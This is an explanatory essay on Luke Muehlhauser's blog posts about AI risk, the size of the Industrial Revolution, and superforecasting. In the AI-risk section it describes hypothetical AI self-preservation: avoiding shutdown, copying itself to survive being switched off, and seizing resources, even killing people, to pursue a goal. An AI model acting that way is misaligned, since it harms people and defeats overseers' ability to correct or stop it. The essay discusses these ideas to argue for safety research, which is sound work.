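# Luke Muehlhauser's blog on AI risk, forecasting and the history of technology

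## The author, the blog and its 2015 replies to critics of AI risk

Luke Muehlhauser is a researcher and philanthropic grantmaker who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. His personal blog, lukemuehlhauser.com, is mostly about music, films and books, but a few posts discuss AI, forecasting and the history of technology. Those posts show how a grantmaker in AI governance reasons about a technology whose largest effects are still to come.

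### Career and blog

Muehlhauser was a blogger before he worked on AI risk. A wiki entry, *Luke Muehlhauser*, links to his earlier blog, Common Sense Atheism, which he has since abandoned. In April 2011 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. He joined the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI more capable than humans. He started as an intern and then became a researcher, as he recounts in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, and in 2011 the board asked him to run the institute. He left in 2015 for a research position at the charity evaluator GiveWell, starting June 1, as he announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*.

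GiveWell then housed Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Muehlhauser has worked ever since. His early research there covered the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting, according to his staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Klemin, 2025, *Monthly Newsletter*). Muehlhauser is now managing director for AI governance and international policy. His team also handled US AI policy until a new colleague took over that portfolio, a change Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026 in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

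The blog has three categories, Lists, Quotes and Musings, and an occasional item appears under News. Its standing pages cover modern classical music, modern art jazz, favorite movies since 2009, animal consciousness and the Industrial Revolution. Very little of the blog concerns AI governance. In mid-2025 the front page showed ten posts going back to October 2023 (Muehlhauser, 2025). Eight were lists of music or books, one explained how to find classical recordings on Spotify with an AI search tool, and one gave Muehlhauser's reasons for resigning from the board of the AI company Anthropic in May 2024. He wrote that it had become complicated to hold the seat while making grants to groups that work on US AI policy, and that the resignation had nothing to do with safety.

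The blog's posts on AI go back at least to May 2015 and offer personal guesses rather than an employer's position. For example, in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) calls one judgement "my own vague guess" and describes his pessimism about AI as an inside view that he discounts in favour of other people's views. His blogging was not always clearly separate from his job, since he wrote that post in his last weeks at MIRI and ended it with a recruiting appeal.

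The posts use some terms from this field. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is one reason a grantmaker in AI might want to measure the Industrial Revolution. An intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, is a rapid rise in machine intelligence once AI systems can improve AI systems. Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* that each generation of intelligent systems would create a more intelligent one, until machines far exceed human levels.

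Convergent instrumental goals are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal. The usual illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes his version. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have a reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them, because it could turn their atoms into paperclips.

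### The list of replies

In August 2015, in his third month at the new job, Muehlhauser began a list of answers to sceptics. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) includes only replies to criticism published after September 3, 2014, the release date of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Each reply also had to engage one specific critic in some detail. Readers proposed an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on why safety work should start early, but Muehlhauser turned it down because it was too general to meet this rule. The rule ties each answer to something a person wrote, but it also means that the list reflects the arguments prominent people happened to make between 2014 and 2017, which may not be the best ones available.

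Muehlhauser wrote nine of the replies. They answer the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, David Buchanan, Jeff Hawkins, Pedro Domingos and Yann LeCun, the economist Alex Tabarrok, the physicist Lawrence Krauss, and several contributors to Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, an online discussion that treated the idea of a coming takeover by smarter computers as a kind of mythology. Ten more replies come from other writers, and the list ends with a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. Muehlhauser kept adding to the list. His reply to LeCun dates from February 2016, and MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Matthew Graves's reply to the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, dates from January 2017.

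Muehlhauser followed each entry with short bracketed labels naming the points in dispute. A reader complained in 2016 that an index by argument would be more useful than one by author. The table below arranges the main labels by argument.

| Label | Critics whom Muehlhauser answers | Critics whom others answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Edge contributors, Ng, Etzioni, Tabarrok, Hawkins, LeCun | Rodney Brooks and John Searle |
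| Malevolence confusion | Edge contributors, Ng, LeCun | Brooks and Searle, Michael Shermer, Steven Pinker |
| Consciousness confusion | Buchanan, Domingos (marked as uncertain) | Searle |
| Convergent instrumental goals | Edge contributors, Etzioni | Edge contributors |
| Intelligence explosion | Hawkins | François Chollet, Ernest Davis |

Six of Muehlhauser's nine replies touch on timelines, where the objection is that dangerous AI is decades away, so work on its risks can wait. LeCun made this objection in a half-joking Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He wrote that any risk of an AI apocalypse would not arise for another few decades. He also called such an apocalypse extremely unlikely and said it would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

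In 2015, Muehlhauser did not expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities) much earlier than LeCun did. In his reply to Wait But Why, a popular blog by Tim Urban, he preferred a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. He disagreed with the sceptics about what follows from such a date. He borrowed a comparison from Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, that if an alien civilisation announced it would land in a few decades, people would not wait until it arrived to prepare.

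The comparison also depends on the premise that safety takes a long time to develop, which Muehlhauser supported with a story about a security expert called Bruce. Bruce has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack, or the Earth will be destroyed. Microsoft built Windows for convenience, compatibility and price, and nobody can add that degree of security at the end. Bruce succeeds only because other teams have already spent decades on systems that they designed from the ground up to resist attack.

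The story answers LeCun's comparison with cars as well as his argument about timing, since a manufacturer can leave out the brakes without being stupid if nobody yet knows how to make brakes for that kind of engine. It assumes that the first AGI designs will resemble Windows in this respect. In 2017 Muehlhauser added a footnote saying that this assumption was contentious and that he gave substantial weight to the views of more optimistic colleagues. He had been just as open before he left MIRI, when he wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2014) that AI risk might turn out to be like the damage to the ozone layer, which governments solved fairly easily once the science was clear, or like climate change.

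Muehlhauser uses the term "malevolence confusion" for the belief that people who worry about AI expect machines to turn evil. He wrote in May 2015 that he was tired of correcting it, "even for many AI scientists". "Consciousness confusion" is the belief that a machine must have feelings or awareness before it can do harm. Critics often hold both beliefs. A reply to the science writer Michael Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Shermer as saying that an "evil" superintelligence would need traits such as vengeance and bellicosity, which no programmer would bother to include. Chalmers answers the point about consciousness by defining intelligence by behaviour alone, so that what a system does to the world matters whether or not it feels anything.

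These replies correct the critics' mistakes but don't prove that AI is dangerous. A machine without malice might also have no tendency to cause harm. The case for danger rests on convergent instrumental goals, so it applies only to systems that pursue goals. Muehlhauser acknowledged this to Urban, pointing out that most AI programs in 2015 were not goal-driven and that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, ran on something like a long list of rules. He expected this to change as systems became more autonomous. Nobody can write an instruction for every combination of take-off point, destination and wind that a military drone might meet, so the operator gives the drone a destination and leaves it to work out the route. The argument is hard to dismiss for critics who accept that AI will become more autonomous in this way, though easier for those who expect it to remain a set of passive tools.

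### The exchange with Jeff Hawkins

Hawkins is an unusual critic because he agrees with the other side on many points. He invented the PalmPilot, a handheld computer of the 1990s, and co-founded Numenta, a company that applies neuroscience to machine intelligence. He thinks that people can build intelligent machines and that these will one day surpass human intelligence, but he denies that they threaten human survival.

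Muehlhauser's list gives four topics for his reply to Hawkins: self-replication, anthropomorphic AI, intelligence explosion and timelines. Hawkins set out his side of each in talks, interviews and books over nearly two decades. Muehlhauser explained his reasoning on the last three in his reply to Wait But Why the same year. His answer on self-replication has to be inferred from the general argument about instrumental goals.

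**Self-replication.** In December 2014 Hawkins told a Silicon Valley audience that AI is not inherently dangerous but the ability to self-replicate is, according to the EE Times summary in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014). The distinction makes some sense, since a virus has no intelligence and does harm by multiplying, while a highly intelligent AI confined to a single computer might do no harm.

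Software, however, is easy to copy. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page of objections and responses from the early 2010s on the forum LessWrong, lists copyability, speed and coordination among the advantages of digital minds over biological ones. A system that plans toward almost any goal also has a reason to copy itself, since the copies can do more work and will survive if somebody switches the original off. Hawkins's distinction is therefore reassuring only if something stops the system from copying itself, such as a lack of access to other computers. Whether developers can guarantee that is a question of security and design, close to what the people he was criticising wanted researchers to study.

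Montana State University's *Chapter 8*, a set of lecture notes on Hawkins's first book, describes his long-held view that intelligent machines are possible but will not act human or deal with us in human ways. In an interview quoted on the LessWrong page, he said that no machine will wake up one day and think "I will enslave my creators."

Muehlhauser agreed with the premise. He told Urban that copying human psychology in detail was almost certainly not the quickest way to AGI, just as engineers did not build aeroplanes by copying birds closely, and that the first such systems would probably be "very alien from our perspective". The response on the LessWrong page also grants Hawkins's point, then adds that most designs for a runaway superintelligence would kill people inadvertently. This answers the objection as Hawkins first put it, because a system with no goals involving its creators could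 still seek their resources.

Hawkins later made a better version of his argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which devotes a chapter to the existential risks of machine intelligence. He complains that people who raise the alarm do not understand what intelligence is. On his theory, the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, learns a model of the world, while drives and emotions come from older structures underneath, so engineers who copy only the neocortex will get the model without the drives. He defended this view in July 2021 on the writer Sam Harris's podcast, in an episode that covered AI risk and the difference between bad outcomes and existential ones (Harris, *The Future of Intelligence*, 2021). Harris pressed him on machines that think so much faster than people that their makers cannot follow what they are doing. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins granted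 that there was risk but denied that it was existential.

This argument is an improvement because it explains where dangerous motives would have to come from. But a model of the world does nothing by itself. Someone has to give a machine a goal before it can run a factory or write software, and Muehlhauser's drone example then applies again. Leaving out the old brain therefore leaves the problem to whoever supplies the goal. Hawkins's argument holds best for a system that only answers questions, but customers appear to want systems that act.

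**Intelligence explosion.** The LessWrong page reproduces Hawkins's two arguments against an intelligence explosion. The first is that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a machine must spend time learning each field, however well designed it is. The second is that growth runs into limits. Hawkins reasoned that a computer that designed faster computers would speed up progress for a while but never produce an infinitely fast one, because exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time at an exponential rate.

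The argument from limits is the weaker of the two. It rules out infinite intelligence, but the case for concern does not depend on intelligence being infinite. Physical limits exist, as the response on the LessWrong page concedes, but they allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. To answer the concern, Hawkins would have to show that the limit is near the human level, and his analogy with computers does not show this.

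His argument from experience is harder to dismiss. According to the LessWrong page, a superintelligence could learn from billions of copies at once and share the results among them almost instantly. Copying helps when many experiences can run in parallel, but it does not shorten a process that is slow in itself, as Muehlhauser knew. When Urban described an AI that leaps to superintelligence in ninety minutes, Muehlhauser replied that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world and that even a one-second experiment is slow by a computer's standards. He also noted that only a minority of experts expected a very fast transition.

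Hawkins and Muehlhauser disagreed about how fast AI would improve itself. Hawkins said that an intelligence explosion would never happen. Muehlhauser thought that human engineers would do most of the work of improving AI until shortly before AGI, and that AI would do most or all of it after that. He also said that almost nobody in 2015 was working directly on self-improving systems. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so the self-improvement loop has partly formed, though its training and experiments still take time.

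It is unclear how much the speed matters. One commenter on the LessWrong page objected that an explosion only makes the problem more urgent. Losing control of the future slowly, through other technologies or many small steps, would still mean losing it.

**Timelines.** Most of the critics on the list thought that advanced AI was far away, but Hawkins, at the same event in December 2014, said of reverse engineering the cortex, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years". Muehlhauser was much more doubtful. He suspected that almost no neuroscientists expected to reverse-engineer the whole brain by 2030, though Hawkins was talking only about the cortex.

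Hawkins's five years ended in 2019, and by his own later account the work is still unfinished. In Life With Machines' *AI Isn’t Intelligent*, he describes deep learning, the method behind today's AI, as fancy pattern matching and says that true intelligence will come only once researchers have figured out how the brain works.

As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers built these systems by training large neural networks on data, without needing to finish reverse engineering the cortex first. Hawkins can still refuse to call this intelligence, but that does little for his case on risk, because the danger depends on what a system can do.

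Muehlhauser's predictions have a mixed record. He wrote in May 2015 that Go programs would soon beat humans, and DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol ten months later. He also expected machine translation to remain below the standard of a mid-level human translator for at least another ten years, which now looks too slow, and the median of 2050 that he took from the survey looks late. He told Urban that artificial neural networks were probably not a good example of the brain-inspired ideas that AGI would need. His broader claim, that a machine could match the brain without copying its design, has held up much better. So has his advice to begin safety research decades ahead, because work done in advance matters more when there is less warning.

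## How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution? The 2017 essay and its data

The replies to critics dealt mainly with when advanced AI would arrive and whether it would be dangerous. Muehlhauser's 2017 essay *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* turned to how large a change it might bring. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI compares its effects to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so it only helps someone who knows how much those revolutions changed.

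The question had a practical use for grantmakers. To do as much good as possible, they can look for developments that might have extremely large effects and try to nudge them in a good direction. Muehlhauser's example is the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded improved farming methods that led to the Green Revolution. Some people credit that work with saving over a billion people from starvation. One success on that scale makes up for many failed grants, and he thought some future developments could be even larger.

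The project began as an investigation for Open Philanthropy, but Muehlhauser became fascinated and continued it in his own time. Vetting and editing the result for his employer's website would have taken more work than it was worth, so he posted it on his own site as a personal project.

### Six measures over three thousand years

Muehlhauser first listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him: happiness and life satisfaction, physical health, economic well-being, social life, and the power to live the kind of life one wants. He then looked for measures with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE and charted them up to 2000. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from about 1760 to 1830, so he compared the period before 1760 with the period after 1800.

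He found no usable long-run measure of happiness or social life. That left six measures:

- life expectancy at birth, for physical health
- GDP per person and the share of people in extreme poverty, for economic well-being
- energy capture, meaning the food, fuel and raw materials that each person uses, in kilocalories a day
- war-making capacity, for technology
- the share of people living in a democracy, for political freedom

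Muehlhauser admits that war-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being. He uses it because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also move people and goods that fast, and because historians have unusually good records of war. The scores come from the historian Ian Morris, who gave the West 250 points for the year 2000 and every army before 1600 less than 0.2.

Muehlhauser estimates that global life expectancy varied by at most about 5 years before the Industrial Revolution, then rose by 2000 to a peak about 36 years above its earlier high. His figures for GDP per person come from the economist Brad DeLong and are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices. They stay between about 90 and 200 until 1800, then reach 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

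All six curves bend sharply upward shortly after 1800. Muehlhauser calls such a lasting bend a trajectory change, and reserves "transformative" for changes of roughly this size. The bend came some decades after industry took off in Britain, perhaps because industry took time to spread and to raise ordinary people's living standards. He assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause, but calls this assumption "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove".

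### Catastrophes and the 15% threshold

A transformative change could also be for the worse, if a catastrophe returned people to pre-industrial conditions within a century or two. To gauge how bad such a catastrophe would have to be, Muehlhauser estimated the death tolls of the worst events in recorded history that lasted three decades or less. The table lists the eight that killed the largest share of the world's population, plus the First World War.

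| Event | Years | World population lost |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Xin Dynasty | 9–24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming Dynasty | 1635–1662 | 4.6% |
| 1918 flu pandemic | 1918–1919 | 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | 2.7% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% |

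None of these events changed the curves for long, and world population typically recovered from the worst losses within a few decades. The time limit excludes the European conquest of the Americas because the deaths occurred over centuries.

Muehlhauser worked out the plague tolls himself because he found Wikipedia unreliable. Its article on the Black Death gave a toll of up to 200 million. He traced the academic citations for that number back to a 1988 *National Geographic* article about fleas, which had combined the tolls of several pandemics.

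His own estimate for the Black Death starts from a low and a high total. The low total assumes that the plague killed a quarter of 75 million Europeans, about 2.1 million people in the Middle East and North Africa, and almost nobody in Asia, which makes 20.9 million. The high total assumes 60% of 80 million Europeans, about 5 million people in the Middle East and North Africa, and 15 million in Asia, for which he had no direct evidence. That makes 68 million. He then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two totals multiplied together:

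√(20.9 million × 68.0 million) ≈ 37.7 million

The geometric mean is 1.8 times the low total and smaller than the high total by the same factor, which makes sense for estimates that differ by a factor of three. An ordinary average would have given 44.4 million. Muehlhauser did not use this method everywhere. For the 1918 flu he guessed 60 million deaths, below the geometric mean of 69.9 million, because he trusted the published records more than the speculation about what they had missed.

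To set a threshold for worry, Muehlhauser relied on events since industrialisation. Before then, most people lived under roughly Malthusian conditions, in which extra output fed a larger population and incomes stayed near subsistence. A disaster in such an economy may be a poor guide to a disaster today. The worst modern case is the First World War and the 1918 flu, which together killed 4.1% of the world's population (0.8% and 3.3% respectively) but did not come close to reversing the gains. He guessed that he should start to worry seriously at about four times that loss, or 16.4%, which he rounded to 15% to avoid false precision. In 2017 that meant about 1.1 billion people.

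He calls the choice of four "somewhat arbitrary", and the historical data can't do much to improve it. His 9.7% for the Black Death implies a world population of about 390 million. His low and high estimates of the death toll would then be 5.4% and 17.5% of humanity, so the plague may have passed the threshold without any transformative effect. He also warns that fewer deaths could be enough, depending on where they occurred, and that a global authoritarian government could bend the curves without killing a billion people.

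A catastrophe might also have prevented an industrial revolution, in which case the charts would show only a flat line. Muehlhauser doubts that this happened, though not with strong confidence. Historians agree that an industrial revolution needed several conditions at once, and the ancient Greeks and Romans had Archimedes's mathematical science, a working steam engine and a geared astronomical calculator without starting one. Anyone who blames a particular disaster for preventing one has to show that all the other conditions were already in place.

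### The companion post

Muehlhauser offered three speculations in a shorter post published alongside the essay. The least controversial is that human well-being was awful by modern standards until the Industrial Revolution, and that most things people care about then got vastly better within a century or two.

He also suspected that two factors, productivity and then political freedom, would explain most of the variation in well-being over recorded history. He lacked the data to test this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables behind many measured ones. He based his case for political freedom as a separate factor mainly on slavery, which he could not chart.

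Muehlhauser thought that the share of people who were not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom. As he read about slavery, he changed his mind several times about whether this measure would match the other curves. Serfdom replaced slavery in much of northern Europe long before industrialization, but slavery flourished in the Islamic world in the same period, and most abolition came after 1800 under British pressure. In the companion post he guessed that slavery rose until about 500 CE, held steady or declined until 1500, rose sharply with the international slave trade and then collapsed. If he is right, one of the most important parts of well-being got much worse in the centuries just before industrialization, and the charts leave it out.

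Muehlhauser also speculates that it would take a lot of deaths, maybe 15% of world population or more, to knock civilisation off its current path. He found this slightly reassuring about a biological disaster that killed 100 million people, a little over 1% of the population. That reassurance treats 15% as something like a safety margin, though in the essay it was only the point at which to start worrying. The evidence better supports the essay's more cautious version, because no catastrophe since industrialisation has quickly killed more than 5% of humanity, so nobody knows what a loss of 8% or 10% would do to a modern economy.

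### How much of the chart is measured

The early parts of the six curves rest on very different kinds of evidence, and Muehlhauser describes most of the weaknesses himself.

| Measure | Basis of the curve before about 1800 |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy | A slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years, to match what historians appear to believe |
| GDP per person | DeLong's estimates |
| Extreme poverty | A gently sloping line that continues backwards from 1820, when the estimates begin |
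| Energy capture | Morris's estimates for the most developed regions of West and East |
| War-making capacity | Morris's scores for the same regions |
| Democracy | Zero, because the dataset starts in 1800 |

DeLong's figures are also indirect. Hanson (1998) explains in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that DeLong estimated early world output from population figures, using a simple relation between population growth and income per person. So only two of the six curves, Morris's for energy capture and war-making capacity, come from broad historical evidence about what they measure, and those two cover only a small part of the world. Muehlhauser guesses that a global energy curve would rise somewhat less steeply.

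He found it striking that the six measures "all run together" when they could have moved independently. This is his weakest conclusion because he drew two of the early lines himself and set another to zero. The difference between the start and end of each curve is much more secure. Every source he saw put life expectancy in ancient and medieval regions below 45, and even 45 is about 20 years below the world average in 2000.

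After the news site Vox covered the project, CarwilBJ objected on Twitter to both the data and the choice of measures. The critic argued that money is a poor way to compare living conditions across cultures and centuries, and that a democracy score of zero ignores the Iroquois and many other societies without states. Energy and war-making capacity, the critic added, are "essentially the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself", so their sharp rise with industrialization is unsurprising.

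The complaint about democracy probably matters little for a world average after 1000 BCE, when most people already lived in farming societies with formal hierarchies. The complaint about energy is more serious because CarwilBJ has a counterexample in the agricultural revolution. Anthropologists found that it gave people more energy per head but worse health and less freedom and leisure. Muehlhauser names the agricultural revolution as the best rival to the industrial one, but he starts his charts thousands of years after it because the data on well-being are limited.

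In his later *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky agrees that life has improved for the average person over the last 200 years or so, but he found no clear upward trend in the 10,000 years before that. He thinks farming probably made life worse at first, because it moved people into settled societies with rulers, slavery and perhaps twice the rate of violent death. Child mortality looks flat from about 400 BCE, and height in Europe from about the year zero. Some improvement had begun by 1300, when homicide in Europe started to fall and incomes started to rise a little faster.

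This evidence, which Muehlhauser did not use, supports his picture of a long period with little progress. But Karnofsky's summary lists sixteen aspects of life and marks the trend for eight of them as unknown, including mental health, friendship, and meaning and fulfilment. Muehlhauser was unsure about happiness too. People living today in conditions like those of the pre-industrial past report much lower well-being than the median, but people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had adapted to theirs.

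### Did growth break from its trend?

Even accurate data can mislead on an ordinary chart. *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a blog reply to Muehlhauser, points out that a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate looks flat for a long time and then seems to explode. The apparent date of the explosion depends on the chart's scale.

Muehlhauser answered by adding a link to a reader's log-scale version. On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so steady exponential growth forms a straight line. The curves still jump between about 1800 and 1870 because growth sped up. In DeLong's figures, a rise from 90 to 200 over 2,800 years averages about 0.03% a year, and the rise from 1850 to 1900 averages about 1.6% a year.

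*How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* also raises the worry that errors grow larger further back in time and could hide slow progress. The log scale does not help with this, because if someone estimated almost no change, the line will look almost flat on either scale.

Three economic studies bear on whether the nineteenth century really broke with the past. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, examined gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model adds random shocks to a simple rule:

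g = s × y^B

Here y is output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady percentage rate. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy can produce more new ideas. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55.

Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths for output from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, each time including the newer data, output was again above the 90th percentile. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, even though his model already allows for acceleration.

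He studies total output, whereas Muehlhauser studies the condition of the average person. Until 1800, most growth in output came from population growth, so global economic growth could accelerate for thousands of years while living standards barely changed.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, was more doubtful about the data. He tested the claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming (B = 1) and found very little support for it. One widely used data series for 10,000 to 400 BCE seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thought a one-off increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution fit the evidence at least as well.

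Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were very noisy, but thought that discarding them should make people more uncertain, not persuade them that growth came in separate phases. A theory of separate phases needs more parameters, and he argued that it poorly fits the better data from after 1500. Garfinkel's result is also consistent with slower acceleration, since growth speeds up at any B above zero. Christiano and Garfinkel disagree about what came before the Industrial Revolution, but both accept that growth rose during the centuries around it.

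Hanson had already modelled history as a series of phases, each with a constant growth rate. In the version he preferred, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, while the industrial phase by itself has a doubling time of 6.3 years. The switch to farming in this model was sharp, but the switch to industry was so gradual that the new phase does not overtake the old one until 2020. His model therefore supports a change as large as the one Muehlhauser describes, but much slower than the bend in the charts suggests.

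### From industry to AI

Muehlhauser used his findings to compare two possible future advances. A universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, about a thirteenth of the 36 years the world gained after industrialisation. It would add less in most other places, where more people die of something else first. He thought AI able to automate most human labour would very probably have a vastly greater effect, but he had no estimate of its size.

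Growth economics later supplied part of the missing argument. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers very effectively. The machines' output pays for more machines, which produce more output.

The historical record makes another large acceleration easier to believe, whichever account of the past is right. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) argues that if the Industrial Revolution was an aberration, then specific new technologies can sometimes change the whole world economy. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* adds that a history of separate phases suggests a faster one could follow. Hanson extrapolates that the economy would double about every two weeks in the next phase, though this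 can only be a rough guess because there have been so few past transitions.

All of these forecasts concern output, while Muehlhauser's comparison was about well-being. Output and well-being rose together after 1800, but the rise of farming increased output and population while, in Karnofsky's view, leaving the average person worse off.

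## Superforecasting in a nutshell: the 2021 post and the evidence behind it

Models of growth and historical analogies give only rough guesses about AI, since no dataset covers a technology that does not exist yet. In *Superforecasting in a nutshell*, Muehlhauser (2021) recommends a method for questions with the same problem, though none of his examples concern AI. They include whether a new product will succeed and whether China will invade Taiwan in the next decade. The method has three steps:

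1. Measure how accurate forecasts are. Hedge funds do this, but journalism, philanthropy, science and US intelligence mostly do not.
2. Find the people who stay much more accurate than everyone else for several years. These are the superforecasters.
3. Put the questions to them and combine their answers.

The second step guards against luck, because people who were merely lucky one year will tend to fall back towards the average the next.

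The third step can be more than simple averaging. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, the psychologist whose research produced the method explains that the average is more accurate if it gives more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. His team then moved the result further from 50%. Suppose five advisers each put the chance of an event at 70%, based on different evidence. Together they know more than any one of them, so the true chance is probably higher. The team's algorithm turned 70% into about 85%. This adjustment helped the team win a tournament, though Tetlock admits that it occasionally failed badly.

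Muehlhauser advises small organisations to buy forecasts from Good Judgment Inc., Hypermind or Metaculus, all of which Open Philanthropy had used. These organisations can ask conditional questions, such as how likely an outcome is under each of two possible decisions. He thinks an organisation as large or secretive as the CIA should consider running the whole process itself, perhaps after a cheap trial with one of these companies.

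### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Resolution is how well their forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast ten elections, and the incumbent wins five of them. Anna gives every incumbent a 50% chance. Ben gives five incumbents an 80% chance, and four of them win. He gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them wins. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts separate likely winners from likely losers.

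The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is calculated by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome for each possible answer to a question (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), then adding up the squares. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

Anna scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 on every question. Ben scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 on the eight elections where he favoured the right side and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 on the other two, so his average is:

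(8 × 0.08 + 2 × 1.28) / 10 = 0.32

The average score also splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so it is 0.5 for both forecasters here. Both also have a calibration error of zero, so Ben's lower score comes entirely from resolution. Anna's resolution is zero. The incumbents in Ben's two groups won 80% and 20% of the time, each 0.3 away from the overall rate of 50%, so his resolution is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18.

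### The tournament

The post's evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed to forecast world events. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. Muehlhauser counts more than 500 questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

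Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports that the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, apparently meaning that its Brier scores were that much lower. Ben's score of 0.32 would have put him near the middle of the field. The best individual in the second year scored 0.14, roughly what a calibrated forecaster would get by being 93% confident every time.

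The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to conditions that tested how training, teamwork and tracking (grouping the best performers together) affected accuracy. The training took about an hour, yet Kokotajlo reports that it improved accuracy in all four years. Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. These teams significantly outperformed every other group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Because the project chose their members for performance rather than at random, the comparison can't show how much of their advantage came from working together.

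*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row instead of falling back towards the average. However, about 30% of them lost their superforecaster status from one year to the next. Muehlhauser's suggestion of looking for the top 0.1% is stricter than the rule the project tested.

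*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, also found consistent differences in skill. The best forecasters were better at spotting patterns, more open-minded and better informed about politics. They spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often.

### Why the agencies did not adopt it

US intelligence paid for this research to improve its own estimates, but Muehlhauser complains that very few people he met in the intelligence and national security communities had heard of it. His example is John Brennan, who ran the CIA until 2017 and did not recognise Tetlock's project when an interviewer asked about it.

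Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, support the complaint but give a fuller explanation. They interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the tournament or the agencies' own prediction market. Analysts traded points in that market on a classified network, and it collected about 190,000 forecasts. The interviewees said that finished intelligence reports cited crowd forecasts only about twice a year. No agency would take over the market permanently, and its funding ended in 2020.

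When asked how such projects could become permanent, 60% of the interviewees pointed to bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, such as analysts' fear of losing status or being blamed for wrong numbers. 56% said decision-makers had little interest in probabilities. Lack of awareness that the tools worked came third, at 48%.

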